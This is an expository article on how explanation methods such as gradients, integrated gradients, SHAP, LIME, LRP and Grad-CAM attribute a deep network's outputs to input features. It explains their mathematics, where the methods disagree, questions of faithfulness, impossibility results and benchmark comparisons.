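# How to apply explanation methods to deep networks trained on real data

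## What explanation methods compute

A deep neural network consists of many layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the outputs of the layer below and applies a fixed nonlinear function to it, often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which returns max(0, z) for a sum z. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a large set of examples. Such networks classify images, texts and medical recordings with high accuracy, but people can't learn from reading the weights why the network assigned a particular X-ray to a particular class.

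An explanation method takes a trained model and shows what its output depends on. The result is usually a list of attributions, which are scores for how much each input feature (such as a pixel, a word or a laboratory value) contributed to one output of the model. Attributions drawn over the input form a heatmap. The method needs a single number to explain, called the target output. For a classifier, this is commonly a logit, the score for one class before the network converts its scores into probabilities.

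*Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) is an early practical guide, based on a tutorial at the signal-processing conference ICASSP 2017, that offers theory, tricks and recommendations for using these methods on real data. It takes the trained model as given and examines how its output varies with its input, without making claims about what the inner parts do. It also distinguishes interpreting a class from explaining a decision. To interpret the class "horse", one searches for the input x that maximises log p(horse | x) − λ‖x‖², where the second term keeps the values of x small. The result is a prototype, often a mostly grey and rather unnatural picture. To explain a decision, one starts from a particular photograph and looks for the features that contributed to the output. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon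 and colleagues, 2020) points out that a prototype is of little help with a borderline photograph. Most later work has focused on explaining single decisions.

The 2017 guide describes two main uses: validating a model and learning about the data. Error on held-out examples is not enough to validate a model, because it only approximates the error in use, and held-out examples often share the quirks of the training set. In one of the guide's cases, two classifiers recognised horses about equally well, but the heatmaps of one mostly highlighted a copyright tag that appeared on many horse pictures. To learn about the data, one group trained a network to tell from EEG recordings (electrical activity at the scalp) whether a person was imagining a movement of the right hand or of the foot, then used attributions to map where in the brain the evidence came from. This use requires more evidence than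 validation does, because an attribution describes the model, and a claim about brains also needs evidence that the model has picked up something real about them.

### Sensitivity and decomposition

Write f(x) for the target output and x₁, …, x_d for the input features. The gradient ∂f/∂xᵢ measures how fast the output changes when feature i changes slightly and everything else stays fixed. Sensitivity analysis, the oldest and simplest approach, turns it into a score:

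Rᵢ = (∂f/∂xᵢ)²

These scores add up to the squared length of the gradient. They therefore divide up the local variation of f and leave its value unexplained. Montavon and colleagues illustrate the point with a network that detects cars. Sensitivity analysis tells the user what would make this image more or less a car. A user who wants to know what makes it a car needs a decomposition, a set of scores that add up to the output itself or to its difference from some reference value. The cheapest candidate is gradient times input:

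Rᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

Sensitivity analysis and gradient times input can rank the same variables in opposite orders. Suppose a risk score is f = 2x₁ + 10x₂ and a patient has x₁ = 5 and x₂ = 0.1, so f = 11. Sensitivity analysis gives x₁ a score of 4 and x₂ a score of 100, while gradient times input gives them 10 and 1. Both calculations are correct, but a doctor would use the first to decide which variable to change and the second to see where this patient's 11 points came from.

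For a real network, gradient times input is an approximation based on a first-order Taylor expansion, which replaces the function near a chosen point with a linear one and drops the remainder. Montavon and colleagues show that the remainder is zero for ReLU networks without biases (the constants that neurons add to their weighted sums), because scaling the input of such a network by a positive factor scales its output by the same factor. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics of these methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) say that the scores add up properly only when f is linear. That condition is too narrow, because the scores also add up properly for bias-free ReLU networks. But most networks in use have biases, so users can't count on the scores adding up properly.

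Decompositions show whether each input feature raised or lowered the prediction, information that squared gradients lose. For example, Samek and colleagues explain why a small network trained on concrete data predicted low compressive strength for one mixture. Low cement content and below-average age lowered the prediction, while a high quantity of blast furnace slag partly offset this.

As ReLU networks get deeper, their gradients can come to resemble white noise, an effect called gradient shattering. Samek and colleagues fed consecutive video frames of a weightlifter to the image network VGG-16 and tracked its score for "barbell". The gradient changed much faster from frame to frame than the score did. Any explanation based on the gradient at a single point is also noisy. SmoothGrad, a common remedy, averages the gradient over many slightly noisy copies of the input.

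### Saturation and integrated gradients

Noise aside, the gradient at a point can miss a feature completely. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give an example with one input and one ReLU:

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays at 1 for all larger x. At x = 2 the curve is flat, so the gradient is 0 and gradient times input is 2 · 0 = 0. By either score, x does not matter, although x is the only input and setting it to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. This effect, called saturation, occurs in trained networks whenever a feature has already pushed a neuron into a flat region, which may well happen with the strongest evidence in the input.

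Integrated gradients, the method that the same paper introduced, averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline x′ to the input. The baseline is a reference input that stands for absence of the features, for example a black image, and its choice can change the result a good deal. The formula is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, with baseline 0, the path runs from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second, so the average slope is ½. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals f(2) − f(0).

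The attributions of integrated gradients always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness, which follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. (The paper calls the requirement that plain gradients break in the example "sensitivity", which has little to do with sensitivity analysis.) Completeness is a useful check on the calculation, but it constrains only the total, so a method that credited the whole difference to the top left pixel would satisfy it too. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore add further conditions, including symmetry, which requires that two features get the same score if they play the same role in the function and have the same values. Among all methods that integrate gradients along a single path, only the one that uses the straight path guarantees this.

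### Removing features: occlusion, Shapley values and LIME

It is also possible to explain a network without gradients, by taking something out of the input and running the model again. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, moved a grey square across an image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. For a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and if the ball was still visible the top prediction became "tennis ball". Occlusion, as the method is called, gives each region the score

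Rᵢ = f(x) − f(x with region i removed)

Occlusion handles the saturation example well, since replacing x = 2 with 0 lowers the output by 1. It does less well when features interact. Take f = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1), with 0 standing for removal. Removing either feature lowers the output from 1 to 0, so each scores 1 and the scores add up to twice the output. With f = max(x₁, x₂) at the same point, removing either feature leaves the output at 1, so each scores 0. Redundant features like these are common in real data, where neighbouring pixels and repeated words carry much the same information.

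The Shapley value repairs this by considering every order in which one could add the features. It comes from a 1953 result in game theory on how to share the proceeds of a joint venture among its partners. Let v(S) be the output of the model when only the features in the set S are present. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is what feature i adds when it joins the features already in S. The first is the probability that exactly those features come before i in a random order. In both two-feature examples each feature now gets ½, and the total is right.

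Exact calculation needs a value for each of the 2^d possible sets of features, which Sarpong and Commey call generally infeasible beyond about 20 features. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features. Users therefore work with estimates, most often from the SHAP family, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* defines v(S) as the model's expected output given the values of the features in S. With no features known, this is the average prediction. The attributions add up to the difference between the prediction for the input at hand and that average.

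Lundberg and Lee also noticed that six existing methods share one form. Each amounts to a simplified model

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φ_d z_d

in which zᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent. They proved that only the Shapley values satisfy three conditions within this form. The attributions must add up to the output. A missing feature must get no credit. And if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, its attribution must not fall. It is a strong theorem, and users sometimes read too much into it. As Sarpong and Commey stress, it holds for a given v, and it leaves open what it means for a feature to be absent. Two programs can both report "the" Shapley values of one prediction and disagree because they fill in the missing features differently.

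LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, fits such a simplified model directly. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, begin by cutting an image into patches of similar pixels, called superpixels, or a text into words. They switch random subsets of these pieces off, run the model on each altered version, and fit a linear model g to the outputs by minimising

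Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

Here z is an altered input and z′ lists the pieces left on in it. The weight π(z) is larger for altered inputs closer to the original. The term Ω(g) penalises complexity, in practice by allowing only a fixed number of pieces into the explanation. The fitted coefficients are the attributions. LIME needs only the model's outputs, so it works on any classifier, but the linear fit may be poor if the model is strongly nonlinear near the input. The choice of pieces also limits what LIME can explain. If a model labels sepia photographs "retro", the presence or absence of particular patches can't explain the label, because the tint is in all of them. Lundberg and Lee found that LIME's usual weights do not yield Shapley values and derived weights that do, which they used in Kernel SHAP.

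### Using the layers: LRP and Grad-CAM

Integrated gradients and LIME depend only on the function that the network computes. Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, makes use of the layers as well. It starts with the output score, which it treats as a quantity called relevance, and passes this quantity back through the network one layer at a time until it reaches the input. The governing principle is conservation. Whatever relevance a neuron k holds, it hands on in full to the neurons j that feed it:

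Σⱼ R(j ← k) = R(k)

Each neuron in the lower layer adds up the shares it receives. If the conservation rule holds at every neuron, the total stays the same from layer to layer and the scores of the input features add up to f(x). Montavon and colleagues compare this to electric current, which splits at each junction of a circuit without loss. The size of each neighbour's share depends on propagation rules that the user selects, because conservation alone does not determine it.

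Because the scores form a decomposition, summing them over groups of features gives another decomposition. A user can add the scores of a pixel's three colour channels to get one score for the pixel, or add the scores over a stretch of EEG signal to get one score per electrode. Montavon and colleagues describe a study in which researchers summed relevance inside and outside the box around an object to measure how much a classifier relied on background.

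Sundararajan and colleagues hold that two networks which give the same output for every input should get the same attributions, even if their internal structures differ. Gradients always satisfy this condition, but LRP can violate it, and so can DeepLIFT, a related method that propagates differences from a reference input. Montavon and colleagues offer a partial counterargument using the function max(x₁, x₂). This function is continuous where the two inputs are equal, but gradient times input abruptly moves all the attribution from one feature to the other at that point. A suitable form of LRP moves it gradually. Whether dependence on internal structure is a bigger problem than jumps between nearly identical inputs depends on the user's purpose, and avoiding either problem doesn't show that the attributions are right.

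Grad-CAM is a method for convolutional networks, the standard image networks of the 2010s. Their layers produce feature maps, small grids that record where in the image a learned pattern occurs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the last convolutional layer, average the gradient of the class score yᶜ over all Z positions of each feature map Aᵏ, and use the averages as weights:

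αₖ = (1/Z) · Σᵢⱼ ∂yᶜ/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

heatmap = max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

The maximum discards evidence against the class. For the networks in the paper, the map has only 14 × 14 cells, and the user enlarges it to the size of the image. The map shows well enough where the cat is, but it is too coarse to show why the network chose "tiger cat", a label for which the stripes matter. Unlike a decomposition, its values do not divide up the class score.

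### Faithfulness, plausibility and the missing answer key

So the same network, input and target output can yield quite different attributions. Two methods can differ even when all their settings match. For f = min(x₁, x₂) at the point (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value all along the path from the baseline. The Shapley value gives ½ to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues, who introduced integrated gradients, call preferring one of these answers "somewhat subjective". Methods also disagree on real tasks. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions.

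Choosing the heatmap that makes the most sense is a poor way to settle such disagreements, because a convincing explanation can misrepresent the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness, how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning, from plausibility, how convincing it is to people. An explanation can have either without the other. For example, a second network trained to imitate human justifications will write plausible ones, but nothing ties them to what the first network computed. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that the worst case may be a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing but unfaithful explanation of it.

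An explanation can also look wrong and still be informative, as in an example from the LIME paper. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out data. The explanation of one prediction featured the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class, so the odd explanation pointed to a real defect in the data and the classifier rather than a failure of LIME.

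Usefulness is also an unreliable sign that an explanation reflects how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would trust the predictions whose explanations look sensible, reject the others and make better decisions, even though the explanations are unrelated to the model's workings by design.

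For a network trained on real data, there is no list of the features the network used against which to check each explanation method. A photograph is labelled "horse" because a person looked at it and saw a horse, but no person can look at it and see which pixels the network relied on. Jacovi and Goldberg note that anyone who understood the model well enough to say would not need the explanation. Human annotations record what a person would have used. Scoring a heatmap by how much of it falls inside a hand-drawn box around the object can therefore mislead, because the network may have used the surroundings. Sundararajan and colleagues mention a picture of a cabbage butterfly in which their method also marks the leaf. That may be an error of the method, or the leaf may have helped the network recognise the butterfly.

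An explanation can be tested more directly on the model by deleting the highlighted features and measuring how far the score falls. However, the score may fall only because the altered image is unlike anything in the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues report that they turned to axioms because no empirical test they could think of distinguished among errors caused by the altered data, the model and the attribution method. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, still describes evaluating faithfulness as an open problem, because researchers have to rely on indirect tests that rest on different assumptions and can give different results.

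Anyone who has a network's weights can recompute every activation exactly, but reducing millions of multiplications to one score per feature discards information. The min(x₁, x₂) example shows that reasonable people can disagree about how to do this even for a very simple function. For this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to fail on some inputs, and they think it is unproductive to keep showing that individual methods are not strictly faithful. They want researchers to measure how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs, and decide whether that is enough for the intended use.

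## Choosing the question, the model and the method

How faithful an explanation must be depends on its purpose, so users should settle that purpose before they pick a method. Engineers at a hospital may want to check whether a network relies on a watermark in the corner of its X-rays. A neuroscientist may use a network to learn from data which brain regions carry information about pain. A bank may have to explain a single decision to the applicant it turned down.

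The engineers need an explanation that is faithful to the network, including its mistakes. The neuroscientist also needs evidence from outside the network. The applicant usually wants to know what would have changed the decision, and a list of contributions to a score can be badly misleading about that.

### The target output

An attribution explains one number, and a classifier offers several. Take a network with the classes husky, wolf and cat, and suppose that its logits for a certain photograph are

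husky = 3m + 2b, wolf = 3m, cat = 0

where m is 1 if a dog-like muzzle is visible and b is 1 if the animal has blue eyes. Both are visible here, so the logits are 5, 3 and 0, and the probabilities are about 0.88, 0.12 and 0.01. Setting m or b to 0 gives each feature an occlusion score:

| Target output | Drop without the muzzle | Drop without the blue eyes |
|---|---|---|
| Husky logit | 3 | 2 |
| Husky logit minus wolf logit | 0 | 2 |
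| Husky probability | 0.09 | 0.39 |

The muzzle ranks first for the husky logit. It scores zero for the difference between the husky and wolf logits because it raises both equally. The eyes rank first for that difference and for the husky probability, but their lead on the probability depends on the other classes' logits. If something else in the picture raised the cat logit to 4.5, removing the muzzle would lower the husky probability by 0.50, and removing the eyes would lower it by 0.42. The muzzle would then rank first for the probability, even though the husky logit and its margin over wolf had not changed.

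The gradient of a probability shows where this dependence comes from. With z for logits and p for probabilities, the gradient for class A is

∂p_A/∂xᵢ = p_A · Σₖ pₖ · (∂z_A/∂xᵢ − ∂zₖ/∂xᵢ)

Explaining a probability therefore means explaining a mixture of differences between the class and its rivals, weighted towards the more probable rivals. When the network is almost certain, every rival's probability is close to 0, so all the gradients shrink towards 0, which is another case of saturation.

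Logits have a different weakness. Adding the same amount to all of them leaves every probability unchanged, so part of a logit attribution may be irrelevant to the decision. The difference between two classes' logits is usually the best target for explaining why the network chose one over the other. The probability is a sensible target when someone acts on it directly, for example when a clinic recalls every patient whose predicted probability of disease is above 20%.

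For a misclassified input, the user also has to choose whether to explain the predicted class or the correct one. Explaining the predicted class shows what led to the error, while explaining the correct class shows what evidence the network still detected for it.

### Is the model good enough to explain?

Low accuracy is a serious obstacle if the aim is to learn about the data, but not if the aim is to find out why a network performs badly. Thomas, Ré and Poldrack (2023), in *Benchmarking explanation methods for mental state decoding with deep learning models*, checked accuracy before they computed any heatmaps. Their networks had to identify what a person was doing or experiencing from functional MRI scans, which record activity across the brain in small cubes called voxels. The researchers set aside 20% of the people, rather than 20% of the scans, so the test showed whether the networks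 could handle new brains. Average test accuracy was 89% for telling pain from social rejection, where guessing gives 50%. It was 96% for five kinds of movement and 78% for four kinds of picture.

For a later test, the same researchers trained networks on scans with shuffled labels. The networks memorised many of the shuffled labels, with training accuracies between 76% and 95%, but their accuracy on other scans stayed near chance. An explanation method will produce heatmaps for such a network as readily as for one that generalises, but its heatmaps are worthless as evidence about the brain.

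A network can be confident and wrong, so its accuracy needs to be measured on held-out data. In *AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026), a benchmark of explanation methods for tabular data, networks gave their wrong answers an average probability of about 0.94. There is no accepted accuracy threshold above which explanations become worthwhile. Even a good network makes errors, so it is sensible to look at explanations of correct and incorrect predictions separately.

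### Would a simpler model do?

Some researchers would rather avoid the problem altogether. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for this in a 2019 paper, arguing that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black-box ones. She argues that no separate explanation of a complex model can be completely faithful, because a completely faithful explanation would be the model itself. A short scoring rule or a small decision tree needs no separate explanation, since people can follow the calculation. Rudin also disputes that interpretable models have to be less accurate, at least when the features are meaningful, such as age or number of previous convictions.

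Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) report figures that support her in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They trained several models on data about 4,937 criminal defendants to predict the risk group that COMPAS, a commercial algorithm, had assigned to each. Logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, and a neural network with four hidden layers both reached 84% accuracy. On data about 1,000 German loan applicants, logistic regression reached 74% and the network 70%. Neither result gives a reason to prefer the network, though the gap on the loan data amounts to only eight of the 200 people tested and may be chance.

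But these are small tables with meaningful columns. Simple models generally do much worse than deep networks on images, text and other raw data, where a single value, such as a pixel, means nothing by itself. Thomas and colleagues expect deep learning to be worthwhile on large brain-imaging collections, but think simpler models would be enough for many studies of a few mental states in tens to a hundred people.

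Another option is to build interpretability into the network, though this doesn't always remove the need for an explanation method. *Applying interpretable machine learning in computational biology* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes networks whose hidden units stand for genes or biological pathways. The developers of one of these networks, P-NET, still applied an explanation method afterwards to score the units.

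The easiest way to decide whether a project needs a deep network is to first train a logistic regression or a small decision tree on the same data. If the simpler model predicts held-out cases as well as the network does, there is little reason to use or explain the network.

### Methods and what they are for

Counterfactual explanations are an alternative to attribution. A counterfactual is a changed input, as close as possible to the original, for which the model decides differently. A bank might tell an applicant that it would have approved the loan if their income were €3,000 higher. This is much closer than a heatmap to what the applicant wants to know. But one decision normally has many counterfactuals, and some are impossible to act on, such as being ten years younger. For images, the smallest change that flips the decision is often a faint pattern of noise that no one can interpret.

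Concept-based methods explain a network in terms of ideas such as "striped" instead of pixels. The user collects pictures that show the concept and pictures that don't, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups by their activations in one layer of the network. The direction that separates them represents the concept. TCAV, the best-known method of this type, then measures the share of a class's pictures for which a small step in that direction raises the class score. The result describes the class as a whole and covers only the concepts the user tested.

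The table compares these alternatives with the attribution methods and lists how many runs of the model each one needs. The run counts and several of the weaknesses listed for the attribution methods come from Sarpong and Commey's comparison.

| Method | Use it to find out | Access needed | Cost per explanation | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, SmoothGrad | which small changes would alter the output most | gradients | one forward and backward run; for SmoothGrad, one per noisy copy | the gradient is zero under saturation and noisy in deep networks |
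| Integrated gradients | how the difference from a baseline divides among features | gradients | one forward and backward run per step on the path | depends on the baseline |
| LRP, DeepLIFT | how the score divides when passed back through the layers | weights and layers | about one forward and backward run | depends on the propagation rules and the network's structure |
| Grad-CAM | roughly where in a picture the evidence for a class lies | last convolutional layer and its gradients | one forward and backward run | coarse, and limited to suitable architectures |
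| Occlusion | how far the score falls without a region | outputs only | one run per region | misses redundant features; creates off-distribution inputs |
| Kernel SHAP | how the difference from the average prediction divides, over all orders of adding features | outputs only | often hundreds or thousands of runs | unrealistic inputs when features are correlated |
| LIME | which simple linear model imitates the network near this input | outputs only | often hundreds or thousands of runs | sampling noise; poor fit where the network is strongly nonlinear |
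| Counterfactual explanation | what change would reverse the decision | outputs; gradients speed up the search | a search with many runs | many answers, some impossible or meaningless |
| Concept-based methods such as TCAV | whether a class score depends on a named idea | activations and gradients, plus example pictures | one run per picture, after collecting examples | limited to the concepts tested |
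| Varying a feature directly | how the output responds to that feature | outputs only | tens of runs for one feature, far more for combinations | varied inputs may be unrealistic |

An off-distribution input is unlike any the model was trained on. Occlusion, Kernel SHAP and LIME all create such inputs when they switch features off.

Computing time matters less than it used to for small models. In Katakam's benchmark, explaining around a thousand predictions of a small network took 0.01 seconds with gradient × input, 2 seconds with integrated gradients, 15 with LIME and 33 with a version of SHAP for neural networks. For a large image or language model, the same ratios can make the slower methods infeasible. Transformers, the networks behind language models, need adapted versions of some methods.

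### How much methods disagree

Many people apply several methods and hope that they agree. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often run into disagreements. They weren't worried about differences in the numbers, which 24 of them considered impossible to compare across methods. They cared whether two methods picked different top features, ordered them differently or gave them opposite signs. The researchers turned these concerns into measures, of which the simplest is

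feature agreement = (number of features in both top-k lists) / k

Stricter versions also require that a shared feature has the same rank, the same sign or both.

The researchers used these measures to compare six methods on tables, news texts and photographs. For the network trained on the seven-feature COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders (a negative rank correlation) for multiple defendants. Feature agreement was higher, but the researchers compared the top five of the seven features, and two random lists of five would share 71% of their entries on average. For a text classifier, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words.

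The highest and lowest agreement between methods both came from photographs. LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored large segments of the picture, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a rank correlation of 0.001 when they scored pixels. Sarpong and Commey give an overall median below 0.5 for this study, but that figure does not appear in the study's main text, and a single figure would not show how much agreement depends on the type of data and the size of the units scored.

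It is more informative to know which methods disagreed than how often they did. On the tabular data, the plain gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed with integrated gradients, but most pairs across these two groups disagreed strongly. The first group measures sensitivity and the second decomposes the output, the same difference that reversed the ranking of the two variables in the risk score 2x₁ + 10x₂. The split appeared even for logistic regression, where anyone can read off the coefficients. A good part of the measured disagreement therefore doesn't mean that any method failed.

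When explanation methods disagree, people often choose between them for poor reasons. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and engineers pairs of explanations of the same prediction and asked which they would rely on when the two disagreed. Participants chose Kernel SHAP 67% of the time and gradient × input 7%. Common reasons were a method's theory or publication date (33%), a better match with intuition (32%) and the habit of using LIME or SHAP for tabular data (23%). A match with intuition makes an explanation plausible, but it isn't evidence that the explanation is faithful to the model.

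The study's finding that 86% relied on arbitrary rules or had no way to resolve disagreements is based on only the 14 participants who had encountered disagreements in their own work. Seven of them had personal rules of thumb, five had no answer and two proposed measuring faithfulness.

### What complete attributions cannot show

Disagreement between methods matters more because good mathematical properties don't guarantee that a method reliably answers the questions people ask. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a whole family of methods with such properties has no guarantee of reliably answering one common question: what happens to the output if one feature of this input changes by a limited amount?

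The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. Completeness means that the attributions sum to the model's output minus its average output over the baseline inputs. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of functions, one for each feature, every feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

Suppose a user wants to tell from the attributions which of two behaviours the model has while feature j stays within a distance δ of its present value, for example whether the output rises or falls with j. A test is any rule that turns the attributions into a verdict, if necessary with the help of a coin. Its specificity is the probability of a correct verdict when the model has the first behaviour, and its sensitivity is the probability of a correct verdict when it has the second. Both probabilities refer to the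 worst case among the models with that behaviour. Then, for every complete and linear method and every test,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss reaches 0.5 on both, so no test can improve on guessing.

Two conditions apply. First, feature j must be able to vary continuously somewhat beyond δ in both directions, and the baseline must give some weight to values outside the δ range. Second, the possible models must include functions that have the behaviour near the input and consist of simple linear pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet the second condition. Linear models do not, and for them the usual attribution methods recover the behaviour.

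An example with one input shows why the result holds. Take the baseline 0, the input x = 1 and two models:

f(x) = x

h(x) = 1.5x up to x = 0.8, and 2 − x beyond it

Both models return 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so every complete method gives x an attribution of 1 in both. But raising x to 1.1 raises f's output to 1.1 and lowers h's to 0.9. The attribution equals the total change in output from the baseline to the input, which doesn't determine the slope near the input.

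For the same reason, an attribution of zero doesn't show that a feature is irrelevant. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values close to zero as a sign that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the trial's survival result.

The theorem differs from Sarpong and Commey's account of it, in which no attribution method can combine completeness, linearity and a form of faithfulness, so that disagreement between methods is unavoidable. The theorem does not compare methods with one another. It also does not cover the plain gradient, which does show whether the output is sensitive to small enough changes in a feature. Because it is a worst-case result, it does not establish whether training ever produces the awkward models.

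For this reason Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments, training ten networks on each of eight data sets, five of tables and three of images. To obtain correct answers, they varied single features of test inputs by up to 10% of the feature's range in each direction and recorded the outputs. They then checked whether attributions predicted the direction of the output's change and which features mattered at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but all methods were near chance on images. The image result is less serious than it sounds because it concerns single pixels, which few users want to know about.

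The practical alternative is to change the feature and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs this would take for a ten-pixel watermark, assuming the output never changes faster than the input. With about 20,000 runs, a user could tell whether a 5% change in the pixels can move the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together, but it is negligible for the bank's applicant, who may care about two or three variables.

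### Benchmarks with different winners

The brain-scan study by Thomas and colleagues shows that the best method can depend on the aim, even for the same network. They tested nine methods by two standards. They measured faithfulness by setting the voxels with the highest attributions to 0, in growing numbers, until accuracy fell to chance. Accuracy reached chance after fewer deletions with DeepLIFT, DeepLIFT SHAP, integrated gradients, LRP and gradient × input than with the other four.

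They measured agreement with other knowledge of the brain by comparing the heatmaps with a standard statistical analysis of the same scans, which tests each voxel separately, and with a meta-analysis of 13,459 publications. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad agreed best, along with two related methods, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM. Guided backpropagation discards negative values as it passes the gradient back through the ReLUs, and guided Grad-CAM multiplies the result by a Grad-CAM map.

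Thomas and colleagues attribute the reversal to redundancy. Mental states tend to involve clusters of neighbouring voxels, and a network can identify the state from a few of them. A faithful heatmap marks only those few, so it looks incomplete next to a map of all the active voxels. The researchers therefore recommend DeepLIFT SHAP for understanding the network, with DeepLIFT and integrated gradients as substitutes. For learning how brain activity relates to mental states, they recommend guided backpropagation or the plain gradient.

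Both recommendations call for some caution. Scans with many voxels set to 0 are unlike real scans, and accuracy sometimes fell below chance because the altered scans consistently resembled the wrong state. A researcher who wants to learn about the brain and judges heatmaps by their likeness to the standard analysis could simply run that analysis, and a heatmap that correctly went beyond it would score worse. Sarpong and Commey also note that guided backpropagation failed an earlier test of whether heatmaps change when random weights replace the learned ones, although it did well on that test with the brain scans.

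No method was best throughout Katakam's tabular benchmark. He compared four common methods with his own, AGOP-IxG, which filters the gradient through a matrix of typical gradients from the training data, then multiplies it by the input's distance from the average. Three tasks used artificial data in which only five or six of the 20 features affected the label, so that he could calculate how much each feature should count. For two real data sets, on incomes and credit-card defaults, he replaced the top-ranked features with their averages, retrained the network and measured the remaining accuracy.

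| Method | Linear task | Sparse nonlinear task | Interaction task | Income data | Credit-card data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.707 | 0.516 | 0.534 | 0.4005 | 0.3787 |
| SHAP | 0.642 | 0.511 | 0.466 | 0.3974 | 0.3755 |
| LIME | 0.696 | 0.358 | 0.230 | 0.3951 | 0.3743 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.559 | 0.403 | 0.432 | 0.3940 | 0.3813 |
| Gradient × input | 0.521 | 0.400 | 0.431 | 0.3942 | 0.3834 |

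*For the artificial tasks, the values are rank correlations with the calculated importance, and higher is better. For the real data, they are areas under the curve of remaining accuracy, and lower is better.*

LIME fits a linear model and, as expected, nearly ties for first place on the linear task but comes last on the other two artificial tasks. AGOP-IxG ranks first on all three artificial tasks but last on the income data. However, the differences on real data are tiny, and Katakam concludes that all five methods find comparably important features there.

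His own method's lead deserves some scepticism, partly because he designed the test. He also calculated the correct importance from the formula that generated the data, mostly as gradient times input, which has the same general form as his method. In addition, the trained networks had fitted their noisy training labels perfectly, so they may well have used some of the irrelevant features. If they did, an explanation that filters those features out would match the formula more closely but describe the network less accurately.

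Chen and colleagues reviewed earlier benchmarks and likewise found no method that generally outperformed the others. A default method for all purposes is therefore hard to justify. Testing two or three candidates on the model and data at hand is more useful.

### Investigating a disagreement

When two of those candidates conflict, Sarpong and Commey propose a short procedure:

1. Check that both methods explain the same target output and score the same units, such as pixels or segments.
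2. Compare how each method fills in absent features and which baseline it uses.
3. Estimate each method's approximation error by comparing it with a run that uses many more samples or steps.
4. Call the disagreement substantive only if the first three steps have not explained it.

Many disagreements between methods end early in the procedure. SmoothGrad has no baseline, so its disagreement with integrated gradients ends at step 2. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value disagree on the function min(x₁, x₂), and this disagreement reaches step 4 because both methods use the same target output and baseline and both calculations are exact. The procedure doesn't show which method to believe. In that situation, Chen and colleagues advise researchers to test faithfulness against cases with a known mechanism, such as DNA patterns to which a certain protein is known to bind, or to run a laboratory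 experiment.

Averaging the conflicting heatmaps often mixes answers to different questions. For the patient whose risk score is 2x₁ + 10x₂, squared gradients give x₁ 4% of the total and x₂ 96%, while gradient × input gives them 91% and 9%. The average, 47% and 53%, is no use to a doctor who wants to know which variable to change or where the score came from.

Averaging doesn't get around the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues either. If several methods are complete and linear and share a baseline, their average is complete and linear too. A user who averages SHAP and integrated gradients therefore still has no guarantee of predicting what happens when a feature changes any better than by guessing. Averaging also doesn't remove errors that the methods share, such as those caused by replacing missing features with the same unrealistic value.

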